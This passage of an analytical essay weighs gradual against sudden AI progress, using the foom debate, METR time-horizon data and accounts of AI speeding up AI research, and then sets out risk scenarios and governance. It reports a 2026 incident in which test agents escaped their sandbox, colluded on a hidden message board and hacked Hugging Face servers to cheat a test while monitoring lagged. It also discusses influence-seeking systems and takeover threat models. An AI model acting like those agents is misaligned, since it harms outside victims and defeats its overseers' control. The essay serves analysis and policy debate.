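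Developers would have to choose explicitly to copy a brain's workings or to give a machine something like a human childhood. A human manner can come as a by-product of training, because the training text is full of it. This is a much shallower likeness, since a model can describe a childhood it never had. Developers may now have to make an explicit choice to remove it, for example by training a model not to claim feelings. Microsoft did not intend its chatbot to declare love in 2023, but a company that notices such behaviour today and leaves it in has at least accepted it.

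## Whether progress has been gradual or sudden

A company could make an AI seem human by adding one feature at a time. Researchers disagree about whether general ability will also grow through small additions, as Brooks expected when he spoke of "a period, not an event", or mostly in one large step. The argument for one large step usually involves an AI that improves itself.

### The 2008 debate

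*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in late 2008 about whether AI progress would be gradual or sudden. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

Yudkowsky thought that a small group could gain a decisive lead by building an AI able to rewrite its own program. Evolution had produced human brains, which had produced science, but scientists could not redesign their own brains. He thought such an AI would get better at rewriting itself, and might go from below human level to far above it in weeks or even hours.

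He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. Each fission releases neutrons that can cause further fissions, and the reaction dies away if *k*, the average number of further fissions each one causes, is below 1. At the 57th layer *k* reached 1.0006 and the reaction began to double about every two minutes, although that layer was much like the one before it. An AI might likewise show little sign of rapid improvement until it crossed a threshold.

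Hanson answered with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools, use the better tools to improve them again, and keep the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. He asked what evidence would persuade an investor that this could work. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build ever better tools for thinking. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the public the first computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. The tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson concluded that most tools need a few important insights, plus thousands of small ones from a large community of builders and users.

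He also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. A large lead is more likely if quality depends on a few crucial choices, and less likely if competitors can learn each other's methods. Yudkowsky accepted the list but added "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought recursivity was why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not.

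AI methods have so far improved much as Hanson expected. Genewein and colleagues write that the compute needed for a given result has been falling largely because of many small changes, with only a few breakthroughs such as the Transformer. One example is the NanoGPT speedrun, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, in which volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024 they have cut the time on standard hardware from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. The 82 recorded improvements made training 33 times faster, an average gain of about 4.4% each. Two of the most active contributors said they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

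It has become harder to imagine a small group building human-level AI, as Yudkowsky did, since a leading model now needs a data centre that only a few companies can afford. His argument about recursive self-improvement is still open, because people made nearly all of those 82 improvements. Hanson's community of tool builders might matter less if AI systems could do all its work.

### Weaker versions first

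Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, took a third position in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He expected AI to transform the world very fast, but without a sudden jump. He predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. At its normal growth rate of about 3% a year, world output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so what Christiano called a slow takeoff would still be the fastest growth in history.

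He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI with an enormous effect, someone will build a slightly worse one with a slightly smaller effect. Many people would profit from the worse one, so they will use it, and the economy will already be changing when the better one arrives. A leap would require a technology that is almost useless until it is nearly complete.

The usual objection is that humans look like such a leap. Chimpanzees are close relatives with brains about a third the size of ours, and they have nothing resembling science. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so a modest change could improve that ability a great deal. AI developers try to make their systems more useful at every stage, so they are less likely to miss a huge gain that is easy to achieve.

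Developers have sold weaker versions first, as Christiano predicted, but the rest of his forecast also needs time for customers to use them. If AI went from useful to superhuman in two years, there would be no time for world output to double over four years in between, even if every intermediate model were sold. World output is still growing at roughly its old rate. Christiano has become one of the most alarmed people in the field. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as seeing a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. The article calls the prediction of an overthrow that soon an outlier even among people who worry about such things. If he were right, AI's abilities would have grown in steps, as he predicted, but too fast for the economic warning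 he had expected.

### Jumps in older technologies

The history of technology gives some idea of how often progress is sudden. In 2020, AI Impacts, the research group that reconstructed Kurzweil's date of 2045, published a study of sudden progress. Its researchers measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. For example, if the record bridge span had been growing by 5 metres a year and a new bridge exceeded the expected record by 500 metres, that would be a 100-year jump.

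A study of 38 measures of technological progress found ten events that clearly delivered more than a century's worth of progress at once on at least one measure, and 53 others that were smaller or less certain. The ten included the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic in 1858, the George Washington Bridge in 1931 and the first nuclear weapons in 1945. About a third of the measures had at least one large jump.

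That share probably overstates how often technologies leap, because the researchers looked for cases where people suspected a leap, but it does show that leaps are possible. AlexNet, the best-known breakthrough in modern AI, was not one of them. The neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, but AI Impacts found that its error rate was less than ten years ahead of the recent trend.

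The nuclear case also shows that whether progress looks sudden depends on the measure. The first bombs were thousands of years ahead of the trend in energy released per kilogram of explosive, but they showed no clear jump in energy released per dollar because they were extremely expensive.

### Smooth gains that look sudden

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In tests such as unscrambling the letters of a word, scores stayed near zero as models grew, then rose steeply.

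Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. Over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, one of which gives no credit unless the whole answer is exactly right. When they scored arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, the same family of models improved smoothly. They also made an ability seem to emerge in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

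Suppose a task needs *n* steps, each with the same probability *p* of being right, independently of the others. The task succeeds with probability *pⁿ*, so the success rate falls to half at *n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*.

| Chance that each step is right | Chance that all ten are right | Length of task done half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 1 step |
| 0.9 | 35% | 7 steps |
| 0.99 | 90% | 69 steps |
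| 0.999 | 99% | 693 steps |

On a problem with about ten steps, all of which must be correct, a model whose accuracy on each step improves from 0.5 to 0.9 goes from almost never answering correctly to doing so about a third of the time. Someone who saw only the final answers would think it had suddenly acquired a skill.

Still, the suddenness is partly real. A customer who needs a correct tax return gets little from one with nine correct steps out of ten, so a model can go from useless to useful in a short time. Forecasters might have seen the change coming if they had measured accuracy on individual steps. Real tasks also differ from the example, because a model may correct its own mistakes or misinterpret the task so badly that every step is wrong.

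Some jumps appeared even when forecasters were watching closely. *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress* reports that OpenAI's o3 solved 25% of the problems in FrontierMath in December 2024, when the previous best was about 2%. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, a later report by the research group Epoch AI, found signs of a broader change, with progress speeding up on several measures at about the time companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

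Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that any test can settle whether progress has been gradual or sudden. Unlike a degree Celsius, a point on an AI test has no fixed size, so going from 40% to 50% might reflect a tiny improvement in ability or a huge one. He argues that scores usually show which of two models is better but not by how much, and that judging the pace of progress requires knowing how much.

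### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, uses a unit with a meaning outside the test: hours of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. A model then attempts each task several times. Its chance of success falls as tasks get longer, roughly following the curve

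*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ),

where *t* is the time a person needs and *b* sets how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the model's time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, though models usually finish them much sooner. The model's even chance of success is an average across such tasks, and its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a manager could divide them among a thousand people.

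In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that the best model had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and found that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Growth from one hour to 27 in 20 months implies a doubling time of about 4.2 months, so the rate depends on which models and tasks researchers count.

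The shorter trend is already hard to measure precisely. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who joined METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026), she thought that was much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. But the plausible range for that estimate was 5.3 to 66 hours. The November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her original forecast, although METR obtained it with different tasks.

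A full-time month of work is about 167 hours. Going from 27 to 167 hours takes log₂(167/27), or about 2.6, doublings. At 3.6 months each, that is about 9.5 months, which would put month-long tasks in September 2027. With the old doubling time of seven months, it would take about 18 months. Several things could break the trend:

- Developers have gained a lot from reinforcement learning. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, written earlier in 2026, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizable share of compute. A tenfold gain per year is the same as doubling every 3.6 months, so METR's November result shows no slowdown yet.
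- Longer jobs require more judgement about what to do, where models are weaker. When METR asked models to design new AI tests, its staff did not judge a single one useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).
- Spending on chips and power stations cannot keep multiplying indefinitely.
- AI could speed up its own development, in which case the doubling time would shrink.
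- Researchers might lose the ability to measure the trend. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours and probably cost over a million dollars. With month-long tasks it would take 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of one person's working time.

Critics argue that even today's horizons mean little. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR drew its human times from a small, biased sample and that the tasks are unrealistic. Most of the tasks involve no other people, for example, and a careless mistake rarely ruins the work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the charts with companies' records of their own researchers' work. By his estimate, models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.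 Estimates based on test scores are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows the code may be several times faster. Even so, Naam's comparison is strong evidence that a 27-hour horizon does not mean a company can hand an AI three days of ordinary work. It is weaker evidence that progress has been slow. He finds little growth at 80% reliability, but OpenAI's agents succeeded on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October 2026, whereas in March they had succeeded on 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks. The length of task they completed about a quarter of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months.

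### AI doing AI research

Those records matter especially because the tasks were AI research, where Yudkowsky's recursivity would appear. OpenAI is pursuing it as a goal. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company already has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By August, its research staff were using 3.1 working days of agents' time for every working day of their own.

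In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* reported that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed unaided rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks in writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that they also had trouble with research judgement and planning experiments, and that people often had to correct work that had seemed finished.

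METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic to find out whether help from AI makes the models themselves improve faster. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they concluded that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured by an index of test scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, but called that figure very uncertain.

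The evidence is hard for outsiders to judge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists other reservations from METR, including that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think rising spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

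Whether the change looks like a jump also depends on access to unreleased models. TheZvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone with only the public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and an unchanged pace otherwise. A steeper slope fits better when Anthropic's newer internal models are included. Outsiders may therefore see a leap at release after the company has seen several months of gradual improvement.

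Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, compared with a twofold gain in the company's progress. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, but the two figures are compatible. If coding and monitoring take up half of a project and AI makes them 12 times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 0.54, of its former time. It goes only 1.85 times as fast, and the half that AI doesn't help with now takes up nearly all the time.

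Much of that half is probably the search for good ideas. Models also seem weak at judging ideas. Newsroom America reports that they did worse than people when METR had them score philosophical arguments. In the NanoGPT contest, the best of the six models METR tried made training only about 1.5% faster, though the models started from a program that people had already improved 78 times. According to The Decoder, the contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle but many weren't very original.

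These results count against a takeoff in 2026, since models still depend on people for many of the best ideas. They are weaker evidence against one in 2028, because models can speed up the rest of the work without matching the best inventors, and most past gains came from small improvements. Forecasters have reacted strongly to the METR study. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project has moved his forecast for an AI that outdoes human AI researchers from around 2030 to 2027, TheZvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*. TheZvi puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 at somewhat under half.

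### Smooth does not mean slow

In March 2025, OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to imagine AGI as a sudden moment when its systems would go from toy problems to changing the world. That view had led to its caution over GPT-2 in 2019. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. OpenAI sells these systems, so it has an interest in describing progress this way, but the record of steady releases supports the description.

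The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that everyone could see the first nuclear test had worked, but no comparable observation would show that a company had built AGI. If people define AGI by what a system can do, reaching it needn't have any immediate effect, because firms take years or decades to reorganise their work around a new technology. If they define it by its effects on the economy, they can identify it only long afterwards.

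This is convincing for a bank or a hospital, which has to retrain staff, satisfy regulators and replace old software, but much less so for an AI company, whose employees can start using a new model the day it finishes training. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of agents rose by 62% between September and October 2026, to $2,400 a day at list prices. The delay that Narayanan and Kapoor describe is shortest in the AI industry, which is also the one industry where faster adoption produces better AI.

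Smooth progress can also be very fast. If METR's trend continued, horizons would grow by 140 hours in the next 9.5 months, after growing by only 26 hours in the previous 20. On a chart that gives every doubling the same height, both periods would lie on one straight line. If AI's help with research also made each doubling take a quarter less time than the one before, four doublings would take about 9.8 months (3.6 + 2.7 + 2.0 + 1.5) instead of 14.4. An unlimited number of doublings would fit into 14.4 months, which is impossible. Genewein and colleagues note that growth of this kind typically runs into limits and levels off long before that point, but nobody knows how capable AI would be when it did.

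## How the route changes the risks

AI that improves gradually could still bring disaster. For example, people could hand their work to machines a little at a time, for sensible reasons, until they had almost no say in what happened to them.

### When institutions stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why governments, markets and cultures serve people as well as they do. One is that people vote, strike and choose what to buy. The other, which the researchers think may matter more, is that institutions depend on people. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and a company needs workers and customers, so neither can neglect people for long. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

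Coffee growers, drivers and baristas serve a customer because she has money, and she has money mainly because her own work is useful to somebody else. In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. If AI did most of the work, the money would go elsewhere, and companies would gradually stop making things for people who couldn't pay. This could happen without any company wanting it, because a company that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to one that didn't.

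States could also come to depend less on their citizens. In countries that live on oil revenue, rulers need little tax from their citizens and can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. It could also automate its police and army, whose human members can now refuse orders. Ideologies have depended on people too, and one that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, but AI could keep such an ideology going without them.

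Kulveit and colleagues argue that turning to governments for help, as people presumably would once they noticed the problem, can move it without solving it. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Citizens can still buy things, but the government no longer needs their taxes, and they now need its payments. Meanwhile, the companies can spend their growing profits on lobbying. Wages would also be a poor warning, because in the paper's simplified model they rise at first as AI takes over tasks, then collapse before automation is complete.

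The argument's weakest step is the inference that people who are no longer needed would be powerless. Pensioners don't earn wages or serve in the army, yet elected governments try to please them because they vote. Norway has had large oil revenues since the 1970s and is still a democracy, probably because it was one before it found the oil. Institutions can therefore survive the loss of some of the dependence on citizens that helped create them. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, and Norway still taxes its people heavily and relies on their work. Neither example shows what would happen if hardly anyone did useful work.

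*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress. This is a good reason to distrust any timetable, since a chip shortage or a political revolt could delay AI for years. It is a weaker objection to the mechanism, which only requires that AI eventually do most jobs more cheaply than people.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents contributing. As in Yampolskiy's scheme, "unintentional" describes the harm, not the AI. For example, a company could deliberately build AGI and sell it to a million firms, each of which then replaced a few clerks. Even a superintelligence that did what people wanted would create strong pressure to hand decisions over to it. In *AI #197*, TheZvi describes people beginning to debate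 this problem in late 2026. Choosing to build AGI therefore does not protect against gradual disempowerment unless someone also plans how society will use it.

### Aiming at what people can measure

Christiano described another slow failure in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A police force, for example, can count reported crimes more easily than crimes it has prevented. AI can try far more strategies than people, so it would become extremely good at reducing reported crime, partly by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. People would improve the measures for a while, but eventually the systems would become too complex for people to keep doing this. They would have to leave the work to other AI systems, which would pursue simple measures of their own.

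Christiano thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people would be getting richer. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

*Against proxy*, a philosophy paper, examines when it becomes harmful to pursue a stand-in for what we care about, such as test scores in place of education. An invented example shows why the harm can come late. Suppose a school has 25 teaching hours a week and spends *x* of them on tested subjects. The true value of the education is √*x* + √(25 − *x*), so the first few hours of anything do the most good. With 4 tested hours, the value is about 6.6. If a head teacher increases *x* to raise scores, the education also improves at first, reaching a value of about 7.1 at 12.5 hours. Beyond that, scores keep rising while the education gets worse, and at 25 hours its value is 5.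 Good early results are therefore weak evidence that it is safe to push a measure further.

The head teacher could stop at 12 hours if she looked at anything besides the scores. Christiano's story depends on people losing that independent view. AI might instead improve it, for example by reading everything a pupil writes in a year, whereas a school now relies on one exam. Christiano gives good reasons to expect AI to exploit measures faster than it improves them, but no data.

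The second half of Christiano's essay describes a less gradual failure. Training might produce systems that seek influence, because doing well in training would help them gain it. These systems would make themselves useful and look harmless. Then a war or a cyberattack might cause many automated systems to fail together, and people would be unable to regain control. Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce such systems. One commenter worried that readers were imagining a bloodless takeover, even though any effective army would by then consist of robots.

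### Power, secrecy and sabotage

The owner of a successful deliberate project could have AI do the work of engineers, soldiers and officials, and so would not need those people's cooperation. This would remove one of the main restraints on dictators. Aguirre expects AI systems run by a handful of giant companies to absorb much of the economy, after which the companies may take over governments, or the reverse. Incremental development can concentrate power too, since few firms can afford to train leading models. But people have more protection when they can switch between several sellers than when their government owns the only system.

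A state with military motives also has reason to hide its work. Levin and Maas thought a government could secretly fund private companies and spread the computing over many sites, because AI equipment doesn't need to be as concentrated as the equipment for nuclear physics. Outsiders would then have little chance of spotting a dangerous mistake. Commercial secrecy already makes such mistakes hard to spot. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports Christiano's complaint that companies hold the crucial information about how fast AI is improving.

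States may race once they think AGI is within reach, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that they would also sabotage one another. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They reason that a state would want to stop a rival that was close to superintelligence, because it would expect to be at the rival's mercy if the project worked and to suffer with everyone else if the rival lost control. It could start by spying, then disrupt training runs with covert cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" and think it could deter states from trying to build superintelligence, much as fear of retaliation deters nuclear attack.

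The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak. Satellites can detect a missile launch, but a data centre training a superintelligence looks much like one serving office workers. Governments have not agreed on which training run would justify an attack. A state might strike too early and start a war over a commercial product, or it might find the project too late. Sabotage is most likely to work against a slow, visible project with a declared aim. It would be much less useful against a sudden breakthrough, and a gradual commercial build-up offers no obvious moment to attack.

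### One project or many

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It worried that a race would leave too little time for safety precautions.

Suppose each project has an independent 5% chance of making an irreversible mistake. With five projects, the chance that at least one makes such a mistake is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If competition also leads each project to cut corners, doubling its own risk to 10%, the total rises to about 41%. Real projects use similar methods and would tend to make the same mistakes, so the real difference between one project and five is probably smaller. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, also found that extra teams can increase the danger, and that the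 danger grew when teams knew more about one another's progress.

A single project might also be easier to guard. TheZvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano's fear that if a company held back a very powerful model for safety reasons, someone would steal it. The company could then lose the benefit of holding it back.

On the other hand, if the only project makes a mistake, nobody else has a comparable model to help detect or defend against it. The project's owner would also have more power than any company has today. The Future of Life Institute's *How to Avoid Two AI Catastrophes* (2026), an interview with Nora Ammann, one of Kulveit's co-authors, names the two catastrophes as domination and chaos. Merging the projects reduces the danger of chaos but increases the danger of domination.

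Existing projects might gain time by agreeing to slow down without merging. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, told Tom Reed that fewer than ten people would probably have to agree, but he found that company heads didn't want to hear arguments for slowing down unilaterally. One careful project could be safer than a race or an agreement if outsiders could stop it. But a government hurrying to beat a rival is unlikely to be careful or to let outsiders interfere.

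### Resemblance to people

Design matters less to most of these dangers than pace or aim, because an AI can take over a company's decisions without seeming human. It matters more to manipulation. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI can readily supply the affection and patience that many people find hard to get from others. They also describe Sydney, the volatile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in 2023. Without anyone planning it, news stories and posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text can now draw similar behaviour from other companies' models, though this has done little harm.

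A brain emulation would have human motives, which people understand better than the motives training produces. But its owner could choose the most obedient volunteer and make a million copies of that person's emulation, which would be very useful to a dictator. The copies might also be able to suffer, so this design carries risks for the AI itself.

### A single attempt

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, extend his older argument that nobody could recall a self-improving AI. They argue that developers can test their methods only on AI that is too weak to kill everyone, but the methods have to work on the first AI that is strong enough. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot bring back for repair. If a probe fails, though, the engineers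 can build another, while nobody would be left to try again after an AI killed everyone.

Lessons from harmless AI systems are least likely to apply to dangerous ones if human-level AI arrives suddenly, because the last harmless system may then be very unlike the first dangerous one. If it arrives gradually, the two may be nearly alike. Even so, an AI with no chance of taking over has little reason to try, and a slightly stronger one might behave quite differently.

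Gradual arrival should at least provide warnings, and Brooks relied on this. But Christiano pointed out in *What failure looks like* that precautions may be so burdensome that people wait for a clear warning before taking them. If those people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see the medium-sized failure that would warn them.

### The Hugging Face break-in

A medium-sized failure happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. The models were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got round both restrictions and shared their discoveries on an improvised message board. Although nobody had told them to attack another company, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports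 that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers.

There had been signs of trouble for nearly two months. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams saw an agent using the message board in late May, and also saw agents reaching the internet. Axios reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. In early July the agents' activity crashed a shared server. The security team rebuilt it without understanding why the message board mattered, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new board, and within days they had gained access to Hugging Face's systems.

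OpenAI did not learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until about a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own models. The victim noticed before the developer did, which is a point in favour of having several independent organisations.

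OpenAI already had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had not applied it to these tests. It later found that the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI's training had also rewarded similar cheating. The models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. When the agents couldn't solve a problem, they looked for other ways to get a good score.

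OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It paused some training and moved staff to safety work, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It also delayed GPT-6 Astra, but launched the model in September. Staff who receive a severe alert must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These measures were expensive and probably useful, but OpenAI took them only after the agents had attacked another company. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during testing.

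The American government's response was slower. In September, Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, demanded answers to 16 questions, and called OpenAI's decision to continue testing "reckless", according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. Other members of Congress introduced a bill to require "kill switches" that could shut models down quickly, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that even narrow attempts to regulate the technology industry have failed over the years.

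The White House had relied on voluntary commitments before the break-in. Branch (2026) argued in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that these commitments could not replace enforceable rules, because they let each developer decide how to test its models and what to tell outsiders. TheZvi reports that in early December, Anthropic's chief executive was still setting out what a law should include.

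### A believer in gradual progress who expects disaster

On 9 November 2026, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that Donald Trump could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the American military. He said the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip if developers went as fast as they could. He hoped the real chance was much lower, and said he had no quantitative model. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) gives the full lecture.

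Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes Christiano as a longstanding believer in relatively gradual progress. His warning is compatible with that belief, because small steps can still come too fast for people to study each one. In 2019 he wrote that if progress were fast enough, much the same failures would happen inside one laboratory rather than across the world.

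In his September 2026 *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano wrote that once AI can do all of AI research, six months might bring more progress in methods than there has been since the Transformer appeared in 2017. He put the risk of losing control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years.

Two months later, he said the risk over one year looked more like 10% than 1%. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his claim that in October, between the two estimates, AI had made more progress in mathematics than in the previous decade. He thought AI research might soon speed up in the same way. He also cited a test built from freelance jobs that take about ten hours. AI now did about 40% of them acceptably, up from under 2% a year earlier. Infobae reports that he had raised his estimate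 of the chance of sustained acceleration from a half to about two-thirds, though he had little confidence in the data.

These figures are personal judgements that the evidence barely constrains. Infobae also cites Gizmodo's remark that urgency helps some safety organisations raise money, though Gizmodo thought it would be cynical to consider only that. Christiano's argument is stronger than his numbers. In Wiblin's summary, the Hugging Face break-in followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main differences were that the agents did not aim to take over and did not treat people as obstacles. Those differences are big, and some of the agents refused to take part. But OpenAI had not meant the agents to cooperate at all, and it took weeks to understand that they were doing so. If models were improving much faster, several generations might appear in that time.

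| Danger | Route on which it is greater | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Gradual arrival with unplanned adoption, even if a company built the AI on purpose | Whether people's rights would last if institutions no longer needed their work |
| Pursuit of easily measured goals | Gradual and unplanned | Whether AI will exploit measures faster than it improves them |
| AI that seeks influence | Any route, but worse if progress is fast | How often training produces it |
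| Concentration of power | Deliberate, especially with a single project | Whether anyone outside could restrain the owner |
| Racing and sabotage between states | Deliberate and led by states | Whether rivals could recognise a dangerous project in time |
| A first failure that is also the last | Sudden | Whether lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones |
| Ignored warnings | Gradual, since a sudden arrival may give none | Whether companies and governments will stop before serious harm |
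| Emotional manipulation | Human-like design | How far people will trust a machine because of its manner |

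## How the route changes what can be governed

A government can forbid, license or hold a vote on a decision to build human-level AI, because somebody has to make that decision at a particular time. Incremental development involves no single decision to regulate. A city council can refuse permission for a new airport, but traffic congestion builds up without anyone applying for permission, so the council has to monitor it and respond, perhaps by charging drivers or adding buses. If human-level AI requires a deliberate decision, a law could in principle prevent it. If it grows out of thousands of useful improvements, Kurzweil may be right that stopping it would mean giving up most technical progress.

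### Drawing a line in front of AGI

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre treats AGI as something that people would have to choose to build. He thinks not building it is easy in one sense, because the only known way to make powerful general AI requires an enormous and expensive computation.

Aguirre bases his rules on three properties. A system is strongly autonomous if it can carry out long tasks in the real world without much supervision, strongly general if it can do many things it wasn't specifically trained to do, and strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at what it does best. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. GPT-4 was general, but it did not match human experts and could do little on its own. Aguirre is mainly concerned about systems with all three properties, and his rules become stricter as a system acquires more of them.

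| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none of the three | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one | No requirement | Depends on the use |
| Strong in two | Developer registers it with a national authority | Authority approves a safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Authority approves a safety and security plan | Developer guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm and builds in a permanent off switch |
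| Above either compute cap | Forbidden until countries agree to lift the cap | Forbidden until countries agree to lift the cap |

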